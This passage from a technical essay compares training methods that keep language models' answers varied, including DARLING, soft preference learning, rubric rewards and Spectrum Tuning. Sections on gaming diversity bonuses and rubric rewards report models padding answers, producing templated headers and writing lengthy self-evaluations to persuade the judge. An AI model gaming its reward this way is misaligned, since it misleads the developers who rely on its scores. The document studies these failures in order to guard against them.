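H(q) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy is more spread out. H(q, s) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the starting policy s. The best policy is then

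q*(y) = s(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

When α equals β, this is the ordinary result. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting policy gives A only 10% of the time.

| α | β | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 76% |

The ordinary objective can either nearly remove the minority's answer or, with a high β, give the starting policy more influence than the annotators. Separating α from β brings the policy close to the 80–20 split, and the match is exact if α is 1 and the starting policy favours neither answer. The method also has a DPO-style version that needs no separate reward model.

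At the optimum, raising α/β is equivalent to raising the DPO policy's temperature over whole answers instead of single tokens. This keeps answers in the same order of probability, which token-level temperature doesn't guarantee. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with soft preference learning, then compared the two on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Soft preference learning had the better tradeoff on every pairing, and on six it also beat min-p and other sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

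On the hardest problems in GSM8K, soft preference learning needed only 84 attempts to match the success rate that DPO reached with 128.

Quality eventually falls as α rises, possibly because a higher α brings the probabilities of likely and unlikely answers closer together. At α/β = 10, an answer that is a million times less probable than another under the DPO policy becomes only four times less probable. Since there are far more ways to write garbled text than good text, a policy at the exact optimum could produce mostly nonsense. Slocum and colleagues report that their models stayed mostly readable even at a ratio of 11, so training probably stopped short of that optimum. They got the best results with α between the ordinary setting and 1, which gives up some proportionality to filter out annotators' mistakes.

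### Other ways to measure distance from the starting policy

Developers can also replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance. Li and colleagues did this in *The Choice of Divergence* because reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. They also note that models often lose earlier skills. Their method had good results on mathematics and database queries.

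Results with preference tuning are less encouraging. Lanchantin and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which DPO with the usual reverse KL penalty had the best accuracy and the worst diversity, while a forward KL penalty had the best diversity but lower accuracy. *SAGE* (2026) warns that letting the model move further from its starting policy often destabilises training. The model may then exploit flaws in the reward or get fewer problems right on the first attempt.

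Changing the penalty also leaves unequal rewards in place, so it preserved only a little more variety in the earlier flatmate example. The forward KL version of MARA did better on chat than MARA with the usual penalty, so developers may do better by changing both the penalty and the rewards.

### Rewarding answers that differ from the rest of the group

GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so it is easy to add a reward for being unlike the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. They trained a classifier on human judgements of whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's reward is

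quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

In one example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it gets two thirds of the credit for its quality. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so they get full credit.

Multiplying works better than adding here. Suppose six of eight answers suggest a rota, one suggests separate plates, and one suggests throwing the plates away. The first seven each have a quality of 0.8, and the last has a quality of 0.1.

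| Answer | Share that differ | Quality + share | Quality × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Separate plates | 1 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Throw the plates away | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

With addition, the bad advice scores slightly higher than the rota just for being unusual, whereas it scores lowest with multiplication. But multiplication doesn't guarantee quality, because a unique answer with a quality of only 0.3 would still beat the rota.

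If the classifier is right, this reward is about Q × (1 − p) for an answer with quality Q and probability p, since the other samples differ from it with probability 1 − p. Without a KL penalty, training stops shifting probability when all the answers still in use receive the same reward. For three answers with qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, that happens at probabilities of about 45%, 38% and 17%, where each receives about 0.50. An answer with a quality of 0.1 can receive at most 0.1, so it disappears, whereas with inverse probability scaling it would keep a probability of about 4%.

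Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user requests. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, after adjusting for length. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers to a prompt differ in meaning.

| Training | Preferred, 8B model | Different answers, 8B | Preferred, 70B model | Different answers, 70B |
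|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

This is the best evidence that training on open-ended requests can improve quality without reducing variety. The diversity scores may be somewhat too high, because DARLING's classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same human judgements. This overlap doesn't affect the quality gains, and DARLING also scored much higher than GRPO on a separate creative writing test. Li and colleagues also report gains on competition mathematics, both when the model gets one attempt and when it gets many.

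Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use embeddings instead of a classifier. Their method, PPR-GDE, compares answers in pairs, using a language model as judge, and asks it twice with the order swapped. An answer that wins both times gets a positive reward, which is smaller if the answer is longer than the shortest winner. The loser gets a negative reward, and training ignores pairs with inconsistent verdicts. PPR-GDE then adds a diversity bonus based on how far the answer's embedding is from the average of its subgroup:

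bonus = (distance − smallest distance) / (largest distance − smallest distance)

Distances of 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.40 give bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The most unusual answer gets the full bonus even if it isn't very unusual, unless the distances are so close together that the method gives no bonuses.

Cao and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to play characters. The models' answers fell into 15%, 26% and 47% more groups by meaning than when the models were trained with GRPO, and they suited the characters slightly better. But the largest model's answers still formed only 2.27 groups on average, down from 3.28 before reinforcement learning.

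### How models can game a diversity bonus

A diversity bonus rewards any difference its measure detects, even if readers don't care about it. If the measure compares exact texts, a model can earn the bonus by rephrasing "propose a rota". If it uses embeddings, a model can earn the bonus by adding an irrelevant paragraph about descaling dishwashers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* raises a similar concern about bonuses for exploring new situations, which can reward irrelevant novelty.

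Cao and colleagues' results show how a diversity bonus can dominate training. When they replaced the pairwise comparisons with a single quality score but kept the bonus, the largest model's answers formed 7.67 groups by meaning, more than twice as many as before any reinforcement learning. The scores fell from 4.99 to 4.22 for staying in character and from 4.93 to 4.32 for knowledge of the character. Both were still slightly above the original model's, so the answers weren't nonsense, but the model missed most of the improvement that training should have produced. Someone who looked only at the diversity measures would have chosen this version.

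Rewarding rare words risks bringing in words that don't suit the task. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and got the same average quality score. Some of the new words suit the title well, such as "omniscient" and "prophecy". Others, such as "perspicacious" and "ennui", seem merely obscure.

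Even a classifier trained on human judgements may treat minor differences as important. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet and says no explanation is needed. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, the model suggests Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, with long explanations. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but the user would end up at the same shop. The example doesn't include GRPO's answers, so the quality reward may have caused the explanations. Still, a bonus that counts new reasons as variety rewards the model for including them.

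Checking quality first limits this, provided the check covers relevance and following instructions. It also helps to define difference by what the user needs, such as which shop or course of action the answer recommends, and to measure diversity afterwards with a method that wasn't used in training.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What decides whether answers differ | How quality enters | What it aims for | Main tests |
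|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Their exact text | Threshold first | Equal coverage of good texts | Chat, molecules |
| Inverse probability scaling | A rule for matching answers | Scales the reward | Shares in proportion to reward | Puzzles, molecules |
| DMPO | Their exact text | Sets the target shares | Higher shares for higher rewards | Optimisation, mathematics |
| DivPO | Model probability, word frequency or a judge | Threshold first | More rare good answers | Personas, stories |
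| Soft preference learning | Their exact text | Part of the objective | A population's proportions, at α = 1 | Chat, mathematics |
| Other divergences | Their exact text | Part of the objective | Keeping more of the starting policy | Mathematics, database queries |
| DARLING | A classifier trained on human judgements | Multiplied by difference | Coverage of good ideas | Chat, stories, mathematics |
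| PPR-GDE | An embedding model | Added to difference | Spread of meanings | Role-play |

Only soft preference learning aims to reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. The other methods would change those shares even if the starting policy already matched the population, or would keep them only by accident. With MARA, an opinion held by 2% of people could become as common in the output as one held by 98%, if both pass the threshold and have the same number of phrasings. That is useful when someone wants a range of ideas, but it would misrepresent public opinion.

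DARLING has the strongest results on open-ended requests. The only direct comparison between two of these methods tests it against DivPO on the same prompts. DMPO and the alternative divergences have had most of their success on problems whose answers a program can check. In those tasks, variety helps a model find a better solution, and nobody has to decide whether two sensible pieces of advice really differ.

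## Which kind of supervision suits which alignment target?

The training methods compared above encourage variety on every prompt, but many prompts shouldn't get varied answers. If a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, every sample should give the same figure. Models should also apply firm safety limits consistently, because people can keep asking until they get a rare exception. If a model refuses to help with a nerve agent 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. Variation in phrasing is usually harmless. For stories, ideas and contested questions of value, people often ask for a second answer because they want a different one.

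A single answer can mix these cases. Advice about a landlord who keeps a deposit should always give the same legal deadline, but it could recommend either a letter or a court claim.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight categories and defines what counts as a meaningful difference in each. Two solutions to a mathematics problem differ if they use different methods, two stories if they differ in elements such as plot or setting, and two pieces of advice if they take different views. A question with one right answer should get the same answer each time.

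They tested these definitions with 22 people, who judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Only half of the people saw the definitions, but the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Language models that used the definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the people who hadn't seen them, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. Embedding distance did worst on questions with one right answer (0.43). It did better than two of the three language models on creative writing, but with only 15 pairs per category this could be chance.

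Jain and colleagues also had models classify each request and then follow instructions about what to vary. When a prompt only asked for different answers, models gave an average of about two answers to questions that have only one. With the task-specific instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one answer to those questions and more varied answers to open-ended requests. The evidence for greater variety is partly circular, because the instructions name the kind of difference the judges look for. The method also depends on classifying requests correctly, which commercial models did about 85% of the time and smaller open models about half the time.

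The extra variety barely lowered quality when judges used a checklist written for each prompt, but it seemed to lower quality a lot when quality was measured by a reward model and variety by vocabulary. Jain and colleagues suggest that the apparent tradeoff may come from using the wrong measures. They may be partly right, but a five-point checklist score could also miss small losses in quality.

### Describing the set instead of giving an example

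A reference is one member of the acceptable set, whereas a rubric describes what the members have in common. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is

Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the flatmate question might require a workable step (weight 5), some thought about how the flatmate will react (3), and no retaliation (5). Good answers that recommend a rota, a talk over dinner or separate plates can all earn the full reward of 1. The best policy under a KL penalty then keeps their starting proportions, as it would with a complete paraphrase lattice, but nobody has to list the answers.

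The same paper compares several ways to use expert answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward: a judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Reward: a judge's rating after comparison with a reference | 31.7% |
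| Reward: model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Reward: model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |
| Reward: human-written rubric | 34.8% |

References were more useful for writing criteria than for imitation or comparison. The test somewhat favours rubric training because it also scores answers with rubrics. It uses greedy decoding, so it can't measure any effect on variety.

Some rubrics need no reference. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method by Viswanathan and colleagues that derives a checklist from the user's instruction alone. In their tests, it was the only method that improved results on every benchmark.

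### How one reference can return through a rubric

A rubric based on a single reference answer can turn that answer's arbitrary choices into requirements. In one example from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is a cautious partial dose of about 150 mEq, and the rubric makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion.

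Suppose another clinician would accept a different partial dose. With the paper's weights, an answer that recommended that dose and met every other criterion would lose 0.19 of the reward. At β = 0.1, that would divide its odds by 6.6. This penalty is right if only one dose is safe, but we can't tell from the rubric alone whether other doses are safe too.

Some rubric-writing prompts make this more likely. Under the template in *RubricHub* (2026), a large rubric dataset, the writer should use the reference to capture "desirable reasoning patterns, and formatting details", but not treat it as content to copy. If a formatting habit from the reference becomes a criterion, it still spreads to every answer.

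Automatic filtering doesn't necessarily remove such criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates five rubrics per prompt and chooses among them by how much more often a stronger model's answers meet the criteria than a weaker model's do. It then adds missing criteria and removes any that the weaker model meets clearly more often. Suppose all five of the stronger model's answers to the flatmate question propose a rota, but only one of the weaker model's three does. "Proposes a rota" would then look like an excellent criterion, with a gap of 67 percentage points. *Rubricon* does instruct the model not to add criteria too specific to one approach, which should help.

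*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a more direct test. In one example, a proposed criterion requires two separate reasoning steps in an answer about which of four numbers is prime. Editing a good two-step answer to break the criterion removes the answer's whole justification, so the criterion at first seems valuable. The method then takes a different good answer, which justifies the choice in one step, and splits that step in two. This doesn't improve the answer, so the method rejects the criterion. For the flatmate question, the equivalent would be to add a rota to a good answer about separate plates and see whether the answer improves.

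### What rubric training does to variety

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training on a fixed rubric can narrow outputs. The team trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge graded the model's answers to prompts from another benchmark. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. The late answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which meet criteria about structure but contain little content.

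Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. Between steps 300 and 600, average next-token entropy on science was 0.295 with the full rubric, 0.347 with random dropout, and 0.356 when similar criteria were dropped together. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 1.34, 1.41 and 1.43 equally likely tokens. The stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was also 7 points higher with 50% random dropout than with the full rubric.

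These runs show that training with a fixed rubric can lead to templated answers. Yang and colleagues compared rubric training only with other rubric training, so the runs don't establish whether rubrics narrow outputs more than references or reward models do. Token entropy also doesn't measure whether two answers give different advice.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RISE-RL* that their training method made a model's stories more diverse. When the model keeps failing certain criteria, the method adds those criteria to the prompt as hints, trains the model on the best resulting answers, and later removes the hints. A language model compared sets of six stories and scored the trained model 5.8% higher on diversity than the original Qwen3-4B.

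That gain is probably small. The judge used a scale from −3 to 3, where 1 means slightly more diverse. If the original model's rescaled score was 0.5, a 5.8% increase is an average margin of about 0.17 on that scale. The judge also had instructions not to require different plots or themes, so six tellings of the same story could score well. The gain may also come from the hints, which ordinary rubric training doesn't use.

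Adding up points for separate criteria also encourages models to include everything. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical model's score for appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps of rubric training and ended at 23.8. A model trained with the paper's method, which groups criteria into broader requirements, ended at 35.3, but its answers still grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. If a rubric gives a point for each option mentioned, the highest-scoring answer lists them all, and every sample becomes the same long list. Such a list may suit a contested question, but not a request for a story.

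Models can also learn to fool the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which models wrote lengthy evaluations of their own answers, apparently to persuade the judge. A developer who uses rubrics therefore needs a second judge that isn't used in training, and should sample several answers to the same prompt to check whether they follow a template.

### A written target with a few firm rules

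A developer can also describe the wanted behaviour for all prompts at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) does this for the company's general-access Claude models. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the constitution relies mainly on principles and reasoning instead of rigid rules, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

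This structure fits the difference between wanted and unwanted variation. A hard constraint should give the same result in every sample. A principle such as concern for a user's wellbeing can support several different pieces of advice, and the reasons behind it help a model handle cases that nobody anticipated.

However, a document doesn't train a model by itself. Azar reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic data and to rank responses. The synthetic answers serve as reference answers and the rankings as preference labels, so both can narrow the range of a model's outputs even when the constitution permits several answers. Whether this happens with Claude is an empirical question.

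### Three kinds of pluralism

Answers to questions of value can be varied in several senses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism, illustrated here with the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?"

- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that people consider acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
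- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from a particular perspective on request, for example as a utilitarian or a Buddhist might.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of that population says no, so do 70% of the samples.

These aims can conflict. A model that always gives the same balanced essay covering every position could be perfectly Overton pluralistic, but its answers would not match those of any population in which people take sides.

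Each target also requires a decision that can't be made from data alone. For Overton pluralism, someone has to decide what is reasonable, and a window that is too wide gives fringe claims false balance. For steerability, someone has to choose which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as a nationality invite stereotypes. For distributional pluralism, someone has to choose a population for the model to match, and a general chatbot has no obvious one. The model will also reproduce harmful views in proportion to how common they are, unless developers first remove unreasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues add that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

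The three kinds also need different tests. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, measures the share of relevant values that an answer covers, how often answers keep to the requested perspective, and how far the model's distribution of answers is from people's. An embedding score wouldn't distinguish between these three measures. On this benchmark, prompting generally worked better than ModPlural, a method designed for pluralism.

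### Several views in one answer

A chat model that gives every view in each response will look less diverse than a base model that gives one view per sample, even though each reader learns more from the chat model. For example, a base model that answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time has an effective number of answers of 1.92, while a chat model that always explains both sides has an effective number of 1.

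*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this explains much of the apparent loss. The study took five answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. On 434 questions about disputed topics, average length rose from 37 words in the base model to 412 in the chat model, and vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as yes or no, and markedly more of the chat model's answers as "both".

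Lake and colleagues checked what the chat model had left out on 50 other open-ended questions. When a base model's answer contained information missing from the chat model's answer, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. They conclude that tuning mostly filtered out poor content and combined the useful parts.

This is a good reason not to treat every fall in diversity as lost information. Some of the large diversity losses on contested topics in newer models could have the same explanation, because embedding distance can't distinguish a repeated balanced answer from a repeated one-sided one. But Llama 2 7B is an old, small model whose base version gave fairly poor answers, so it had less information to lose than a stronger model would. A "both" label also doesn't show whether the answer gave each side's best arguments. And combining views in one answer doesn't help with fiction, since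 one story can't contain five different plots.

An Overton answer names each option and the reasons for it, whereas bland advice such as "find an arrangement that suits you both" leaves the user to think of them.

### Training for a distribution

Log loss is best suited to distributional pluralism, since its optimum reproduces the proportions in the data. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, individual preferences, poems and random numbers. Each training example has a task description followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to different questions. The model learns by SFT, with the loss computed only on the outputs.

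For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can infer from the earlier ones which person or process it is imitating. The method therefore trains the model for steerability as well as to match a distribution.

The researchers started from three base models and tested them on 22 tasks that each have many valid answers. They gave the models only a description of the task and counted the different valid answers in 100 samples.

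| Model | Spectrum Tuning | Better of the base and standard chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 24.0 |

The standard chat models gave mostly valid answers but repeated them. The base models varied more, but fewer than 20% of their answers were valid.

Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The comparisons covered three models and seven datasets, mostly of human responses, from sources not used in training. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target (0 is a perfect match) was 0.069 with Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the chat models. This is a stronger test of generalization than the survey experiment described earlier, where the test questions had also appeared in training.

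The data probably matter more than the special format for this purpose. When Sorensen and colleagues computed the loss only on the first output, which is close to ordinary SFT, the divergence was 0.067. Training on the later outputs mainly helped the model learn from examples in the prompt.

The drawback of Spectrum Tuning is a weaker assistant. The tuned models performed about as well as their base models on general tests and generally worse than the chat models, and they often missed precise instructions such as "in five words". When people rated the validity of Gemma's answers to two sets of chat prompts, Spectrum Tuning gave more distinct valid answers than the base model on one set. On the other, it did no better than the base model with a few examples in its prompt.

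### Should I report my colleague?

Suppose a user writes, "A colleague has put two private taxi rides on expenses, about £30 in all. Should I report it?" Sensible advisers might recommend talking to the colleague first, asking HR about the rules without naming anyone, telling a manager, or leaving it unless it happens again. Whatever the advice, the answer should never invent a legal duty to report or suggest using the information to pressure the colleague. If the user's contract requires staff to report false claims, leaving it is no longer acceptable.

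Suppose advisers recommend the four steps 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of the time (these proportions are invented), and the starting policy has learned these proportions. The table gives the best policy under each kind of supervision, with β = 0.1 wherever there is a reward. Answers that recommend the same step count as one answer.

| Supervision | Talk first | Ask HR | Tell a manager | Leave it | Effective number |
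|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference, SFT | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 3.08 |
| One reference, closeness reward | 85% | 13% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.34 |
| Three references, closeness reward | 89% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.07% | 1.24 |
| Twenty references, closeness reward | 51% | 34% | 12% | 3% | 2.56 |
| Rubric that accepts all four steps | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 3.08 |
| Rubric with a criterion for talking first | 77% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1.62 |
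| Scalar preference reward | 98.9% | 1.1% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.00001% | 1.02 |
| Distributional target | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 3.08 |

The SFT row assumes there are enough similar questions for the model to learn the proportions. The closeness reward is 1 if the answer matches any reference and 0 otherwise. The references are drawn at random from the advisers.

Three references narrow the policy more than one does. With one, talking first earns an average of 0.45 and leaving it earns 0.10, a gap of 0.35. With three, at least one reference recommends talking first 83% of the time and leaving it 27% of the time, so the gap grows to 0.56. With twenty references, the gap shrinks to 0.12. A developer could remove it with only four references by choosing one for each step.

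The first rubric requires a proportionate step (weight 5), a reminder to check the employer's policy (5), a mention of the risks (3), and no invented duties or threats (5). All four steps can earn full marks. The second rubric adds a criterion (3) for talking to the colleague first, as a rubric writer might after reading only one reference. The other steps then lose 3/21 of the reward, and the effective number drops by almost half.

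In the preference row, we assume that annotators' favourites split in the same proportions as the advisers' recommendations. The recommendation to tell a manager almost disappears, although 15% of annotators like it best.

The distributional target keeps all four steps, but it is a strange way to advise one person. The user would have a 15% chance of being told to go to a manager, whatever the circumstances, and might get different advice if they asked again. It would be the right target for a request such as predicting how 1,000 employees would respond.

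For this user, the best answer would probably set out the main options and say which facts should decide between them, such as what the contract requires and how safe the user's job is. If the user then supplied those facts or asked for a single recommendation, the model should adapt its answer. A rubric could describe such an answer, with a limit on length so that listing more options doesn't always raise the score. The model's samples would all be fairly similar, which would be fine because each would show the user the real choices.

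### Matching the supervision to the target

The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of request. Where the recommendation is a reward on open-ended tasks, developers would also need to correct any unwanted starting bias, for example with MARA or a reward for differing from the rest of the group.

| Target | Suitable supervision | Main costs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and calculations | Reward for a correct answer, with any valid method allowed | Needs reliable answers or a program to check them | Strong for accuracy, mixed for keeping several methods |
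| Firm safety limits | A written rule and a pass-or-fail check, tested with many samples | May lead to refusals of harmless requests | Mostly reasoning, with no direct comparison of methods |
| Translation and other text with a fixed meaning | SFT on references, with varied paraphrases for scoring | Human paraphrases are expensive | Strong for scoring, moderate for training |
| Stories and ideas | Quality reward multiplied by difference in content | Needs a good judge of difference, and models can game it | Moderate, from a few experiments on chat and fiction |
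| Practical advice | Rubric tested against different kinds of good answer, with bad advice ruled out separately | Rubrics take work and can lead to long or formulaic answers | Good for quality in medicine, weak for variety |
| Contested values, one user | Coverage of the reasonable views, and steering on request | Longer answers, and someone must decide what is reasonable | Weak to moderate, with much of it from older models |
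| Opinions of a population | SFT on answers from many of its members | Needs representative data, and can weaken general assistance | Strong for familiar survey questions, moderate for new tasks |
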